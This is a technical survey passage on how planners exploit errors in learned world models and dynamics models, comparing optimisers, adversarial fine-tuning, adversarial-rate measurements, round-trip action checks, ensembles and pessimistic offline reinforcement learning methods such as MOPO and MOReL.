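The half-cheetah results matched their prediction about efficient optimisers. When they optimised a plan with Adam, the predicted reward rose far above the reward the plan actually earned. With CEM, the gap was smaller. On the cart and pole, which has one action dimension, neither optimiser exploited the model. With replanning at every step, Adam drove the half-cheetah simulator into unstable states, whereas CEM still earned an average return of about 11,000.

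### Where the comparison breaks down

The fast gradient sign method is surprising because it stays within $\epsilon$ of a real image, so the classifier fails on inputs that look just like the ones it handles well. Planners have no such limit, so their exploited plans are closer to fooling images than to small perturbations. For example, if a model is trained on ordinary driving, a wrong prediction about turning the wheel to full lock at motorway speed is an extrapolation error. Failed plans are therefore weak evidence that dynamics models are fragile close to their data. For the same reason, a guarantee that holds within a small distance of the training data does not cover a plan that lies further away.

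Nobody intends the attack, either. An attacker selects for wrong answers, whereas a planner selects for low predicted cost, which good plans also have. The mosaic that the classifier labelled a cat had no chance of containing one, but a planner usually has a goal that it can reach, so real solutions compete with false ones. A planner therefore won't necessarily return an adversarial plan just because one exists, and only measurements on actual planners can settle how often it does.

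The planner's lack of intent is less reassuring once engineers add a safeguard to the planning objective, such as a penalty for unfamiliar actions, because the planner then minimises that penalty too. If a neural network computes the penalty, the search can find action sequences that both this network and the dynamics model get wrong, much as an attacker who knows the defence could.

Another difference is that a classifier that mislabels an image gets no correction unless a person checks the label, whereas a controller that executes a bad plan observes where the system actually went. It can use that observation to replan and recover, and the outcome is also a correct training example from the region where the model was wrong. The 15 unsuccessful rounds of retraining on fooling images are therefore a poor guide to what retraining can do for a planner. This argument is weaker when mistakes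 are dangerous, such as exceeding a reactor's pressure limit, because the training data can't be collected safely.

There is also more to check in a plan than in an image. The model predicts a state after every action block, and a second model can test whether the planned actions fit the predicted transitions, as Tian and colleagues later did. So the poor record of detectors for adversarial images doesn't show that adversarial plans are equally hard to avoid.

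### Adversarial training for a world model

If the comparison is sound, a defence that works for classifiers should also help planners. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on DINO-WM in a paper published in December 2025 and later revised. On PointMaze, plans found by gradient descent had a predicted cost clearly different from their cost in the simulator. This gap nearly disappeared with CEM, but Tian and colleagues later found that CEM exploits the same model on Wall.

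Agrawal and colleagues offered two hypotheses for why gradient-based planning performs poorly. One is that gradient descent passes through action sequences that lead to unfamiliar states, where the model's errors compound. The other is that the predicted cost, as a function of the actions, has many poor local minima and flat regions. Only the first describes model exploitation. If the planner gets stuck in a poor local minimum, the predicted cost stays high, and that prediction may be accurate.

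Their comparison of optimisers suggests that many of the planning failures come from the search getting stuck. On the unmodified model with replanning, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised success from 42% to 68% on PointMaze and from 12% to 80% on Wall. But on Boney and colleagues' half-cheetah, Adam exploited the model more than CEM did. A better optimiser helps if the search is getting stuck, but hurts if it is finding errors in the model.

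Each hypothesis led to a way of fine-tuning the model. Online fine-tuning addresses the unfamiliar states:

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory as the start and the goal.
2. Plan between them by gradient descent in the current model.
3. Execute the plan in the simulator and encode the states that it really reaches.
4. Add the planned actions and the true states to the data, and continue training.

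Adversarial fine-tuning addresses the shape of the cost. It needs no planner and no simulator, only the recorded data. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes $\delta_z$ to the latent state and $\delta_a$ to the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, and it trains the model to predict well in spite of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a,\ \|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\right].$$

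Agrawal and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with the fast gradient sign method. They start from a random change within the limits, take one signed step of size $1.25\,\epsilon$ and clip the result back to $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent gave similar results and took longer.

The formula keeps the recorded next state as the target even though the action has changed. Keeping the target fixed is reasonable for a classifier, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, but a slightly different push moves a block to a slightly different place. The method therefore trains the model to understate the effect of small changes. This makes the predicted cost smoother but the model somewhat less accurate, so the limits have to stay small.

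The table gives success rates in per cent, first for a single plan and then with replanning.

| Model | Planner | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | Adam | 54 / 76 | 24 / 68 | 10 / 80 |
| Original DINO-WM | CEM | 78 / 92 | 90 / 90 | 32 / 82 |
| Online fine-tuning | Adam | 52 / 76 | 14 / 88 | 18 / 80 |
| Online fine-tuning | CEM | 90 / 92 | 62 / 96 | 54 / 90 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Adam | 82 / 92 | 70 / 94 | 34 / 94 |
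| Adversarial fine-tuning | CEM | 94 / 92 | 88 / 98 | 30 / 94 |

Agrawal and colleagues measured the 32% for CEM on Wall themselves. They could not reproduce the 74% that Zhou and colleagues published, and they printed that higher figure in their results.

After adversarial fine-tuning, Adam with replanning matched or exceeded CEM on the original model in all three tasks, in about a tenth of the time. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 test problems each. The standard error would then be as high as 7 percentage points, so Adam's lead over CEM on PointMaze, 94% against 90%, could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 70% for single plans on the same task is very unlikely to be.

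The gains from adversarial fine-tuning probably come largely from the smoother cost. For single plans on PointMaze and Wall, fine-tuning helped Adam considerably but made almost no difference to CEM. CEM uses no gradients, so it has less to gain from smoothness, whereas a model that had become much more accurate on unfamiliar actions should have helped both planners. PushT fits this explanation less well, since CEM rose there from 78% to 94%.

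Results on other tasks were less consistent. When a robot arm pushed a rope into shape, adversarial fine-tuning cut the remaining distance to the goal from 1.73 to 0.93 under gradient descent, matching CEM on the original model. When the arm arranged about a hundred small particles, the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.24 under gradient descent but rose from 0.22 to 0.28 under CEM. Agrawal and colleagues also repeated the Wall test with IRIS, a different world model, but no combination solved more than 8% of the problems.

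They also tried giving gradient descent a better starting point. They trained a network to predict the recorded actions from the start and the goal, and the planner began from its output instead of random numbers. With Adam, replanning and the original model, this raised success on PushT from 76% to 84%, but lowered it from 68% to 54% on PointMaze and from 80% to 32% on Wall. The data for PointMaze and Wall come from random actions, which may be why imitating them gave a poor start, but even a good start doesn't keep the search near the data.

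### Why training on the planner's own trajectories did not help

Online fine-tuning corrects the model on the sequences that the planner actually produces, which should give it an advantage over adversarial fine-tuning. On PushT, the original model had a larger one-step error on planned trajectories than on expert ones, and online fine-tuning reversed this. Yet Adam's success rate hardly changed, going from 54% to 52% for single plans and staying at 76% with replanning.

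Accuracy on the planner's trajectories was therefore not enough. Adding data from those trajectories doesn't necessarily smooth the cost between them, so gradient descent can still get stuck. Retraining also changes the cost that the planner minimises, so the next search may end somewhere the new data don't cover, much as attackers found new fooling images after every round. The error measure would miss part of this problem, because it starts each one-step prediction from the true state and so ignores the errors that build up when the planner unrolls the model.

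The amount of data may also have played a part. For PushT, Agrawal and colleagues used 6,000 trajectories for online fine-tuning and the full set of about 20,000 for adversarial fine-tuning. For PointMaze, they used 500 and 2,000. Simulation is slow, particularly on Wall, where 25 steps took about 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 0.03 seconds in the model. Yet Wall is the only task on which both methods used the same number of trajectories, 1,920. With Adam and replanning, adversarial fine-tuning still did better there, at 94% against 80% for online fine-tuning.

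Online fine-tuning did best in one test with Adam. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on PointMaze to 50 steps and replanned after every action, it reached 96%, compared with 88% for adversarial fine-tuning and 70% for the original model. On PushT at the same distance, it matched the original model at 16%, while adversarial fine-tuning reached 26%.

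## How often do planners end in plans that only the model believes?

To find out how often the search gives up a good plan for one that the model wrongly rates higher, researchers have to compare what the model predicts for a plan with what happens when the system carries it out. A benchmark's success rate doesn't show how often this happens.

### Expected and obtained reward

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared predicted and actual reward on five simulated systems, from the cart and pole to a humanoid. They trained dynamics models on 500 recorded episodes and planned with CEM, using either the learned models or, as a control, the simulator itself. The predicted reward was rarely too high with the simulator, but often too high with the learned models. For the humanoid, the learned models gave predictions that were too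 high at almost every time step. For the other four systems, the most common difference between the learned models' predictions and the actual reward was close to zero.

In one plan for the humanoid, it floats in mid-air. In another task, where the controller has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, the planner tried to pull the ball in through the bottom of the cup. The model did predict collisions between the ball and the cup when the researchers ran it without a search. The error appeared only when a planner searched for action sequences that avoid the collision, so an ordinary check of the model's predictions would have missed it.

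The optimizer's curse produces a gap between predicted and obtained reward even when the planner picks the best plan available, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the choice was bad. Evidence that the search did harm must show that the planner had a better plan and discarded it.

### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues describe a test for this in their preprint. They run the planner once on each problem with its usual budget. After every round of the search, they take the plan that the planner would return if it stopped there, reset the simulator to the initial state, and execute the whole plan without replanning. If the plan from some round reaches the goal and the final plan doesn't, the search has lost a solution it already had. The adversarial rate measures how often this happens:

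$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}}.$$

For each plan they also record the predicted cost and the true cost. The true cost is the same distance to the goal's features, but computed from the image the simulator actually reaches.

On Wall, they tested the released DINO-WM model with its released CEM planner on 148 problems. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost started to rise after round 11. The planner had a working plan after at least one round in 122 problems, but its final plan failed in 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%.

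Luck alone can't produce a rate of 52%. Executing 30 plans per problem gives the planner 30 chances to succeed by luck, which could inflate the rate, but the same test found no lost problems on other combinations of model and task. Tian and colleagues also found that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working one in all 61 problems on Wall that allowed the comparison. This is expected from a search that lowers the predicted cost as it goes, but it rules out the explanation that the search moved from a working plan to one with a higher predicted cost.

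The test requires resetting the system to the same starting state 30 times for each problem. That is easy in a simulator but slow or impossible on most physical robots, and all the results come from simulation.

### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues ran the test on thirteen combinations. They added another released latent world model, JEPA-WM, and a task called Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to reach a target.

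| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
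| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

They divide the planners into seven that need repair, with rates of 14% to 68%, and six that are sound, with rates of at most 8%. The boundary between the groups is uncertain, because the two planners closest to it each lost 15 problems and the difference between their rates could be chance. The overall spread is clear, though, and rates depend heavily on the task. DINO-WM with CEM loses half of its solutions on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues had also found CEM robust on PointMaze.

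The adversarial rate gives no information about problems that the planner never solved. A planner can have a low rate because its search seldom finds a working plan, so the rate has to be read together with the success rate.

### The fault behind the losses on Wall

The highest rates of such plans come from DINO-WM on Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced them to a mistake in the training data. Each image is stored with the agent's position, but the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images and only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. The adversarial plans use actions that are too large, but this error makes them look correct in the model's predictions.

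To confirm the cause, they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions. With positions recomputed in the simulator, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. With positions read from the images, success was 85% and the adversarial rate was 3%. On a set of 50 problems, success was 42% after fine-tuning on the original labels and 84% after fine-tuning on corrected ones, so the extra training did not cause the improvement.

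The rates of 52% and 68% are therefore a poor guide to what a planner does with a model trained on correct data. Such a fault can easily go unnoticed. The model's validation loss was normal, presumably because the held-out data contain the same contradiction. The earlier examples of model exploitation involved regions with little data, but here the model is wrong about ordinary actions that appear many times in its training data, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

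Mislabelled positions on Wall can't explain the losses on Reacher and Cube, which use other data. On TwoRoom, repairing the model itself had little effect on planning. Tian and colleagues re-estimated the statistics the network uses to normalise its features, which cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's success rate went from 77% to 76%, and its adversarial rate from 7% to 10%.

### Why clipping the actions isn't enough

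If adversarial plans use actions outside the range of the training data, an obvious remedy is to limit every sampled action to that range. Tian and colleagues found that this cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of planned actions had been out of range before the limit, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%.

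The plans that fail on Cube therefore consist mostly of individually familiar actions in a sequence that the model predicts wrongly, as in the example of the car at full lock and motorway speed. A limit on single actions can't exclude such a sequence. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the rate of adversarial plans from 7% to 1%, but it also lowered success from 77% to 70%, so some of the large actions had been useful.

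A model can also be wrong very close to a recorded action. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, searched near each recorded action for another whose predicted outcome was closer to the recorded next state. They found such actions in four environments, but executing them in the simulator from the same starting state left the system farther from the recorded outcome than the original action had. A planner with that outcome as its goal would choose the worse action. They then trained LeWM to stop favouring these alternatives, which raised its success from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 67% to 72% on Reacher but made almost no difference on TwoRoom. Errors near the data are therefore part of the problem, but these modest gains suggest that they are not all of it.

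### Why the predictions don't reveal the failures

Another remedy would be to let the planner search freely and reject any plan that looks suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, where each later plan either still works or has become adversarial. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

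| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The distance to the training data fails because the planner searches for a plan whose predicted end state has features close to those of the goal, which is a real image. A successful search therefore ends at a realistic prediction, whether or not the real system will get there. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. On Cube, 95% did.

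Scores based on the actions did a little better on Wall, at 0.61 for the largest action in the plan and 0.63 for the share of actions outside the range of the data. On Cube, where most actions are within that range, neither exceeded 0.56.

### How well predicted costs rank the candidates

CEM uses the predicted cost only to rank candidates, so another way to study the problem is to execute many candidates and compare their predicted and true rankings. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, when the search had narrowed. This percentage plays the same role as the fraction in the formula for a plan's expected true value. Since 44% is still positive, the average doesn't explain why the true cost rises. Presumably the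 relation has reversed on some problems, or among the candidates with the lowest predictions.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, give a condition under which a model is certain to rank two plans correctly. Suppose the encoder preserves distances exactly, and the model's error about the end of a plan is at most $\epsilon$ in feature space. Then the ranking is correct if the plans' real costs differ by more than $2\epsilon$. Many candidates differ by that much early in a search, but few do later, when the candidates are nearly alike.

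They also measured the agreement for LeWM models they trained. For each of 30 start-goal pairs on PushT, they ranked 64 random action sequences by predicted cost and by real distance to the goal state. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.28. Additional training to infer actions from the features raised the correlation to 0.41 and success with replanning from 49% to 93%. A version with only part of that training had a correlation of 0.42 but solved just 64% of the problems. Agreement on random plans is therefore not enough to predict how well a planner will do, probably because CEM mostly searches plans that are far from random.

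In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted cost of each candidate plan on PushT with its cost after execution, which they calculated by encoding the real outcome with the same model. For a LeWM-style model, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.17. Of the tenth of candidates with the best predicted costs, 15% to 17% were also in the best tenth by outcome, compared with 10% for a random choice. Training the encoder so that a network could infer the action from two successive states raised the correlation to about 0.40 and the overlap to about 27%.

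These two studies show that predicted cost can be a poor guide to which candidate is best, even on PushT, where Tian and colleagues found few lost solutions. Neither study counts lost solutions, though, and their models are not the released ones in the table above. A weak ranking also doesn't imply a high adversarial rate, since a planner can pick a worse plan from several that work and still reach the goal.

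### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A planner can also check whether a plan's actions match the states that the model predicts for them. If the model predicts that the agent moves two units to the right, the planned actions should move it that far. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds this check to the planning objective. An inverse-dynamics model infers the action from two successive predicted states, and the objective penalises differences between the inferred action and the planned one. The paper reports better planning across four world models and six tasks, including navigation and the manipulation of soft objects, and the same accuracy as the usual planner with much less computation.

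Tian and colleagues argue that checking single actions is the wrong test for models that predict one state per block of five actions. Many different blocks lead from the same first state to the same last state. If each action is a displacement along a line, the blocks (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both move the agent by 2, so the two states don't identify which block the agent used. A network trained on squared error does best by guessing the average over all such blocks, say 0.4 for every action.

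Suppose the model predicts that five actions will move the agent by 2, and the network guesses from this that each action was 0.4. If the plan is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), the model's prediction is correct, but the squared error between the plan and the guess is 3.2. If the plan is 0.5 for every action, the agent should move by 2.5, so the prediction is wrong, but the squared error is only 0.05. Checking each action separately therefore penalises the correctly predicted plan 64 times as much as the wrongly predicted one. If the network infers only the sum of the five actions, the correctly predicted plan has a squared error of 0 and the wrongly predicted one has 0.25.

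Their measurements on TwoRoom fit this argument. A network that inferred the sum of the five actions from two encoded images explained 96% of the sum's variance on held-out data. Inferring the five actions separately worked no better than guessing their average, even with a network more than twenty times larger.

The resulting method, which they call the round-trip check, works as follows:

1. Encode the images in the world model's training data, and train a small network $g_\phi$ to infer the summed actions $s(a_t)$ of a block from the latent states before and after it.
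2. During planning, unroll the world model along each candidate as usual, which gives the predicted states $\hat z_t$.
3. Apply $g_\phi$ to each pair of successive predicted states and compare its output with the planned sum:

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|g_\phi(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2 .$$

4. Add this error to the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ and let the planner minimise the total:

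$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $H$ is the number of blocks, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by $\sigma(r)$ and multiplying by $\sigma(\hat c)$ puts the two terms on the same scale, as in ACID, so that $\beta$ alone sets how much the penalty matters. Tian and colleagues chose $\beta$ from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

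The world model is unchanged. The extra network takes 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and adds 0.2% to the planning time. For Cube, it takes 15 minutes and adds 3.1%.

The penalty doesn't have to identify adversarial plans reliably. It only has to be larger for the adversarial plan than for the working one by enough to reverse the model's preference. With $\lambda$ for the whole weight in front of $r$, the condition is

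$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}})-r(a^{\text{work}})\big]>\hat c(a^{\text{work}})-\hat c(a^{\text{adv}}).$$

On Wall, the check raised the success of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. The same planner reached 82% with labels corrected in the simulator, but the check came close to that without requiring anyone to find the fault. Stopping CEM at its best round would have given 56%. An ensemble of five models, with a penalty where their predictions disagree, reached 61%. The largest gain was for MPPI on JEPA-WM, from 56% to 94%.

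The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, though only five of the gains were statistically significant. On Reacher, success rose from 37% to 41%. The motors there apply torques to the joints, so the effect of a block of actions depends on more than their sum. For planners with low adversarial rates, the check brought no significant gain, and success often fell, for example from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT and from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners, so the adversarial rate has to be measured first.

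A planner that minimises the penalty may eventually find plans that exploit it too. With the check in place, doubling the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60 lowered success from 76% to 65%, which is still much better than the 28% without the check. On Cube and TwoRoom, success stayed about the same.

In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a further risk, which is that a world model's predicted states can contain information about the action that real states lack, because the model receives the action as an input. They trained a version of LeWM on PushT to make actions easy to infer from its predictions. The error in inferring actions fell to 0.01 on predicted states but was still 0.17 on real ones, and a network trained on the predictions did much worse on real transitions. Tian and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their network on real transitions. But an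 action can still agree with its predicted effect when that effect won't occur. For example, a predicted step through a wall could pass the check if its length matches the planned actions.

### What remains after replanning

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Tian and colleagues reported for each method with CEM, first for a single plan and then with replanning. The middle row uses their own network with ACID's target, the single actions, so it tests that choice of target and not the complete ACID system.

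| Planning cost | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost only | 39 / 88 | 64 / 70 | 77 / 85 |
| With a check on single actions | 64 / 76 | 71 / 75 | 78 / 83 |
| With a check on the sum | 76 / 89 | 79 / 81 | 81 / 87 |

On Wall, replanning hides the problem almost completely. The released protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and success is measured after the second plan. The check raised the first plan's success rate from 54% to 66%, but the second plan removed nearly all of that difference. Replanning recovers much less on Cube, where CEM alone solved 70% of the problems and CEM with the check solved 81%, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Recovery is probably harder on Cube because a robot arm that has dropped a cube far from its target has to find it and pick it up again in the remaining steps.

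## How can a planner be kept near its data when actions are free variables?

The round-trip check changes the planner's objective but not its search. Older remedies do the same by averaging several models, lowering the score of unfamiliar states and actions, or ending a predicted trajectory when it reaches them. The planner can still propose any action sequence, so these remedies work only if the new objective gives a low score to sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

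### Averaging over several models

Comparing several networks trained on the same data can show where their predictions are unreliable, which a single network's prediction does not. Where data are plentiful, the networks all have to fit the same examples, so they make similar predictions. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on their random initial weights and on randomness in training, so they tend to differ.

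Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a planner called PETS on this idea. It uses five networks, each trained on its own resampled copy of the data. Because the samples are drawn with replacement, each network misses about 37% of the recorded transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the system itself, which more data would not remove. Uncertainty due to limited data shows up as disagreement between the networks.

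To score an action sequence, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the system, called particles, from the current state. It assigns each particle one of the five networks and samples every next state from that network's distribution. The score is the average return of the 20 particles. CEM searches for the sequence with the best score, and the controller replans after every action. On half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic, a leading method that uses no dynamics model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole, and a single deterministic network did worst.

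Averaging the predictions of several models makes exploitation harder because a plan gains little from an error in only one of them. In the earlier example with 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the errors on unfamiliar plans had a standard deviation of 3. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 1.3. The best unfamiliar plan then has a predicted value of 2.4 instead of 7.2, so the planner usually chooses the familiar plan worth 3.2.

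But models trained on the same data have correlated errors. If half of the error variance is shared by all five models, the best unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of 5.2. The planner chooses it again, and its actual value is −1.7. Adding more models can't remove the shared half, so even with a thousand, the best unfamiliar plan would have a predicted value of 4.6.

Networks share an error when the data lead them all to the same wrong answer. All five would probably predict that the car turns cleanly at full lock and motorway speed. Mislabelled data also cause shared errors, which probably explains why penalising disagreement recovered only part of the lost success on Wall.

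PETS doesn't penalise disagreement directly, and whether disagreement lowers the average return depends on the reward. In pole balancing, the reward is highest in one position, so particles that scatter away from it lower the average. In half-cheetah, the reward is proportional to forward speed, so one particle that shoots forward can make up for several that fall behind. Boney and colleagues trained PETS ensembles on half-cheetah for 300 episodes, and planning with Adam still drove the simulator into unstable states, so averaging was not enough to protect the models from a strong optimiser.

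### Subtracting the model's uncertainty from the reward

Pessimistic methods lower the predicted return where the model may be wrong. They come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, with no new experience to correct the model. Two well-known examples from May 2020 train a policy inside the model instead of searching for one action sequence, but a planner could apply the same penalties to its plans.

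Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The guarantee assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalty then covers the most by which the model could overrate a policy, so the penalised return is never higher than the real one.

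Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy, $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ its penalised return in the model, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the discounted sum of $u$ along its predicted trajectories. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised return. In the last step, the model may underestimate $\pi$'s return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

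In theory, the penalty must be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error estimate of only 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead. For $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Chua and colleagues had already warned that such a network's variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. The penalty may therefore be small where the model is most wrong.

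The penalty still helped in most tests. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty. They used twelve simulated locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had the higher average on eleven, though often by less than the spread between runs. The exception was a dataset of mixed expert and weaker behaviour for hopper, a one-legged robot. MOPO scored 24 there, against 56 for MBPO and 112 for imitating the data.

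A policy trained with a penalty can still go beyond the recorded behaviour. In another test, the data came from a half-cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

### Halting at the edge of the data

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. A detector $U$ labels each state and action as known or unknown. Any unknown pair sends the simulated system to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave:

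$$\hat P_p(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) & \text{if the pair is known},\\ \text{HALT with probability 1} & \text{if it is unknown or } s\text{ is already HALT}.\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the learned model. The reward stays $r(s,a)$ until the system reaches HALT, and from then on it is $-\kappa$, a large penalty, at every step.

The guarantee assumes that, for every pair labelled known, the model's distribution of next states is within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the real one. If the distribution of starting states is also correct, the pessimistic model overrates any policy by at most

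$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this is about 20 on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. Even a very accurate model therefore leaves some room for exploitation.

No one can check the condition on $\alpha$ without knowing the real dynamics. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and label a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. If all four make the same mistake, the detector labels the pair known, and the policy can exploit the mistake without penalty.

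In MOReL's experiments, a policy trained without halting at first improved in both the learned model and the real simulator. After several hundred updates, its real return fell sharply on hopper, half-cheetah and a two-legged walker. With halting, the real return rose almost steadily, and the pessimistic model never overestimated it by much. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64, compared with the 37 reported in MOPO's paper. It scored higher than MOPO on every hopper and walker dataset but lower on every half-cheetah dataset.

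Yu and colleagues point out that the gradual penalty, unlike halting, lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the penalty and halting in one framework. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still halts trajectories in the same way, but with no negative reward afterwards.

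Pessimism also makes the result depend on what the data cover. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced data from a half-trained policy with the same amount from random behaviour, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on ant, a four-legged robot. They prove that in the worst case no offline method can avoid such a loss if the best policy needs states and actions missing from the data.

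*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the theory of both methods takes the reward function as given. When a planner aims at a goal image, its reward is a distance between features, so the guarantees would cover only errors in predicting those features.

### Penalising unlikely trajectories

Boney and colleagues had taken a more direct approach in 2019. They reward a plan for resembling past experience, using the probability density of its states and actions:

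$$G_{\text{reg}}=G+\alpha\sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau).$$

$G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ is a short window of consecutive states and actions, and $\alpha$ is the weight on familiarity. Because the density covers states and actions jointly, it can be low for full steering lock at motorway speed even if that speed and that steering angle are each common in the data.

A gradient-based planner needs only the slope of $\log p$, which a denoising autoencoder can supply. This is a network that receives a recorded window with Gaussian noise added and learns to recover the original. Trained on squared error, the best such network $g$ outputs the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy input $\tilde x$. Let $p_\sigma$ be the density of the noisy data, and $\mathcal N(\tilde x;x,\sigma^2)$ the density of reaching $\tilde x$ from $x$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Differentiating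 $p_\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma^2\,\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\int (x-\tilde x)\,p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;x,\sigma^2)\,dx=p_\sigma(\tilde x)\,\big(g(\tilde x)-\tilde x\big),$$

and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ gives

$$g(\tilde x)-\tilde x=\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde x).$$

For a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 0.25, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8. It moves an input of 1 toward the mean by 0.2 and an input of 5 by 1, so the correction grows with distance from the mean. The planner can add this correction, scaled by $\alpha$, to the gradient of the predicted return.

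The experiments used a simpler version that subtracts $\alpha\|g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\|^2$ from the predicted return. It worked as well as the exact gradient and can also be used with CEM, which needs only a score.

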